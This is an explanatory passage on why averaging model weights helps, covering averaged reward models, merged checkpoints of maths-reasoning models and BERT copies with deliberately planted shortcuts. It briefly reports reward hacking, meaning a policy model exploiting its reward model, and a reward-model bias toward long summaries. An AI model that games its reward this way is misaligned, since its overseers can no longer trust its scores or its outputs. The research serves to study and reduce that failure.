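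A language model trained against a reward model made by averaging the weights of six others won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against the best single reward model. The judge was the same large model that had labelled the training data, so the figure doesn't directly measure human preferences. Averaging the weights of two reward models worked better than averaging their outputs. Using ten reward models instead of six delayed reward hacking further but did not raise the best result.

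### Shared features or different ones?

Ramé and colleagues emphasise the features that runs share, while the original theory emphasises those that differ between runs. An example shows how the two are related. Suppose again that a run learns each of six invariant features with probability 5/6 and each of 400 spurious features with probability 1/20. The table compares a typical run with the average of very many runs.

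| | Total invariant weight | Spurious features in use | Weight of each | Total spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 5 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Averaged outputs | 5 | 400 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Averaged weights | 4.2 | 400 | 0.0025 | 1 |

Averaging outputs spreads the same total spurious weight over 20 times as many features, which is diversification in the original sense. Averaging weights also reduces that total from 20 to 1. With averaged outputs, an adversary could still outweigh the invariant features by pointing all 400 spurious features at the same wrong class, but with averaged weights the total is too small for this.

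The two accounts are compatible, and both require the runs to differ in their unreliable features. But with many runs, as with the planted shortcuts in BERT, averaging weights acts more like a filter that keeps what most runs learned. Ramé and colleagues compare this to invariant learning, with training runs in place of environments. They also say the original theory was "mostly developed for prediction ensembling", their term for output averaging.

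A weakness of the comparison with invariant learning is that a feature every run learns may still be unreliable. If all the reward models score long summaries higher, Ramé and colleagues expect their average to do so too. Their formula implies that weight averaging could strengthen this bias relative to features that fewer runs learn. If every run learns to reward length but only 80% learn some sign of real quality, averaging outputs scales the two features by 1 and 0.8, while averaging weights scales them by 1 and 0.64.

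### Early and late checkpoints of reasoning models

Dang and colleagues applied weight averaging to models that solve mathematics problems, and they explain its success without the toy model. They distinguish single-try accuracy from many-try accuracy, the chance that at least one of K attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability ρ on each attempt, its many-try accuracy on that problem is 1 − (1 − ρ)^K.

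Researchers fine-tuned two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on worked solutions. Single-try accuracy kept improving, but many-try accuracy peaked early and then fell, because the models increasingly repeated one line of reasoning for each problem. Averaging the weights saved after the first pass through the data with the final weights largely fixed this. At suitable mixing ratios, the averaged model beat the final model on single tries and the early model on many tries.

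In practice, someone has to choose one answer from the many attempts, by majority vote or with a reward model. When answers were chosen this way on the MATH500 test set, an even mix of Gemma checkpoints did 5 to 7% better than the late checkpoint. The mix was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching higher single-try accuracy with less data.

Dang and colleagues explain the result by how success rates vary between problems. Suppose a model's single-try accuracy is 50%. If it solves every problem half the time, four tries are enough for 94% of problems. If it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, four tries still solve only 50%. More generally, they prove that

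mean many-try accuracy ≤ 1 − ((mean error)² + variance)^(K/2),

where the mean error is the single-try error rate averaged over all problems, and the variance is that of ρ between problems. Longer fine-tuning lowered the mean error but raised the variance. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, did the opposite. Averaging the weights lowered both.

This describes how averaging two sets of weights changed the success rates, but not why. "Diversity" here means variety in a model's answers, not in the features it uses. Most of the test problems also resembled the training problems, a case in which the toy model predicts little gain. In one experiment that did involve a shift, the researchers trained a larger model on general reasoning problems and tested it on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, which has only 30 problems. Averaging again improved both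 kinds of accuracy.

Dang and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a problem similar to the one BANG is meant to solve, may contribute to the loss of variety. But raising the temperature also makes a model less confident, and it never matched the many-try accuracy of the final averaged model, so lower confidence can't fully explain the averaged model's advantage.

### Evidence about the cause

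Weight averaging is now common in language models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) lists uses that include preventing forgetting, coping with shifted data and resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that build averaging into training, for example by merging checkpoints instead of gradually lowering the learning rate. These applications are good evidence that averaging is useful, but they do little to explain why.

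*Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) instead attributes the success of early merging methods to the models lying in connected regions of low loss. This explanation is only partial, as it was for CLIP.

Zaman and colleagues came closer to testing the cause by planting shortcuts in copies of BERT and controlling which ones the copies shared. They also used a measure called Fisher information to estimate how much each skill depended on each weight. Shared skills tended to depend on similar weights in each copy, while unshared skills depended on different ones. This suggests how averaging could preserve shared skills and dilute unshared ones, and it supports the filter that Ramé and colleagues describe more than the spreading of risk over many features.

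Zaman and colleagues gave each copy different training data, so the copies were bound to learn different shortcuts. Ramé and colleagues trained all their reward models on the same data, so the models could differ only because of the order of the examples, the training settings and the starting checkpoint. Both theories depend on how many unreliable features are shared by runs on the same data, but neither Ramé and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues measured this in their language models.
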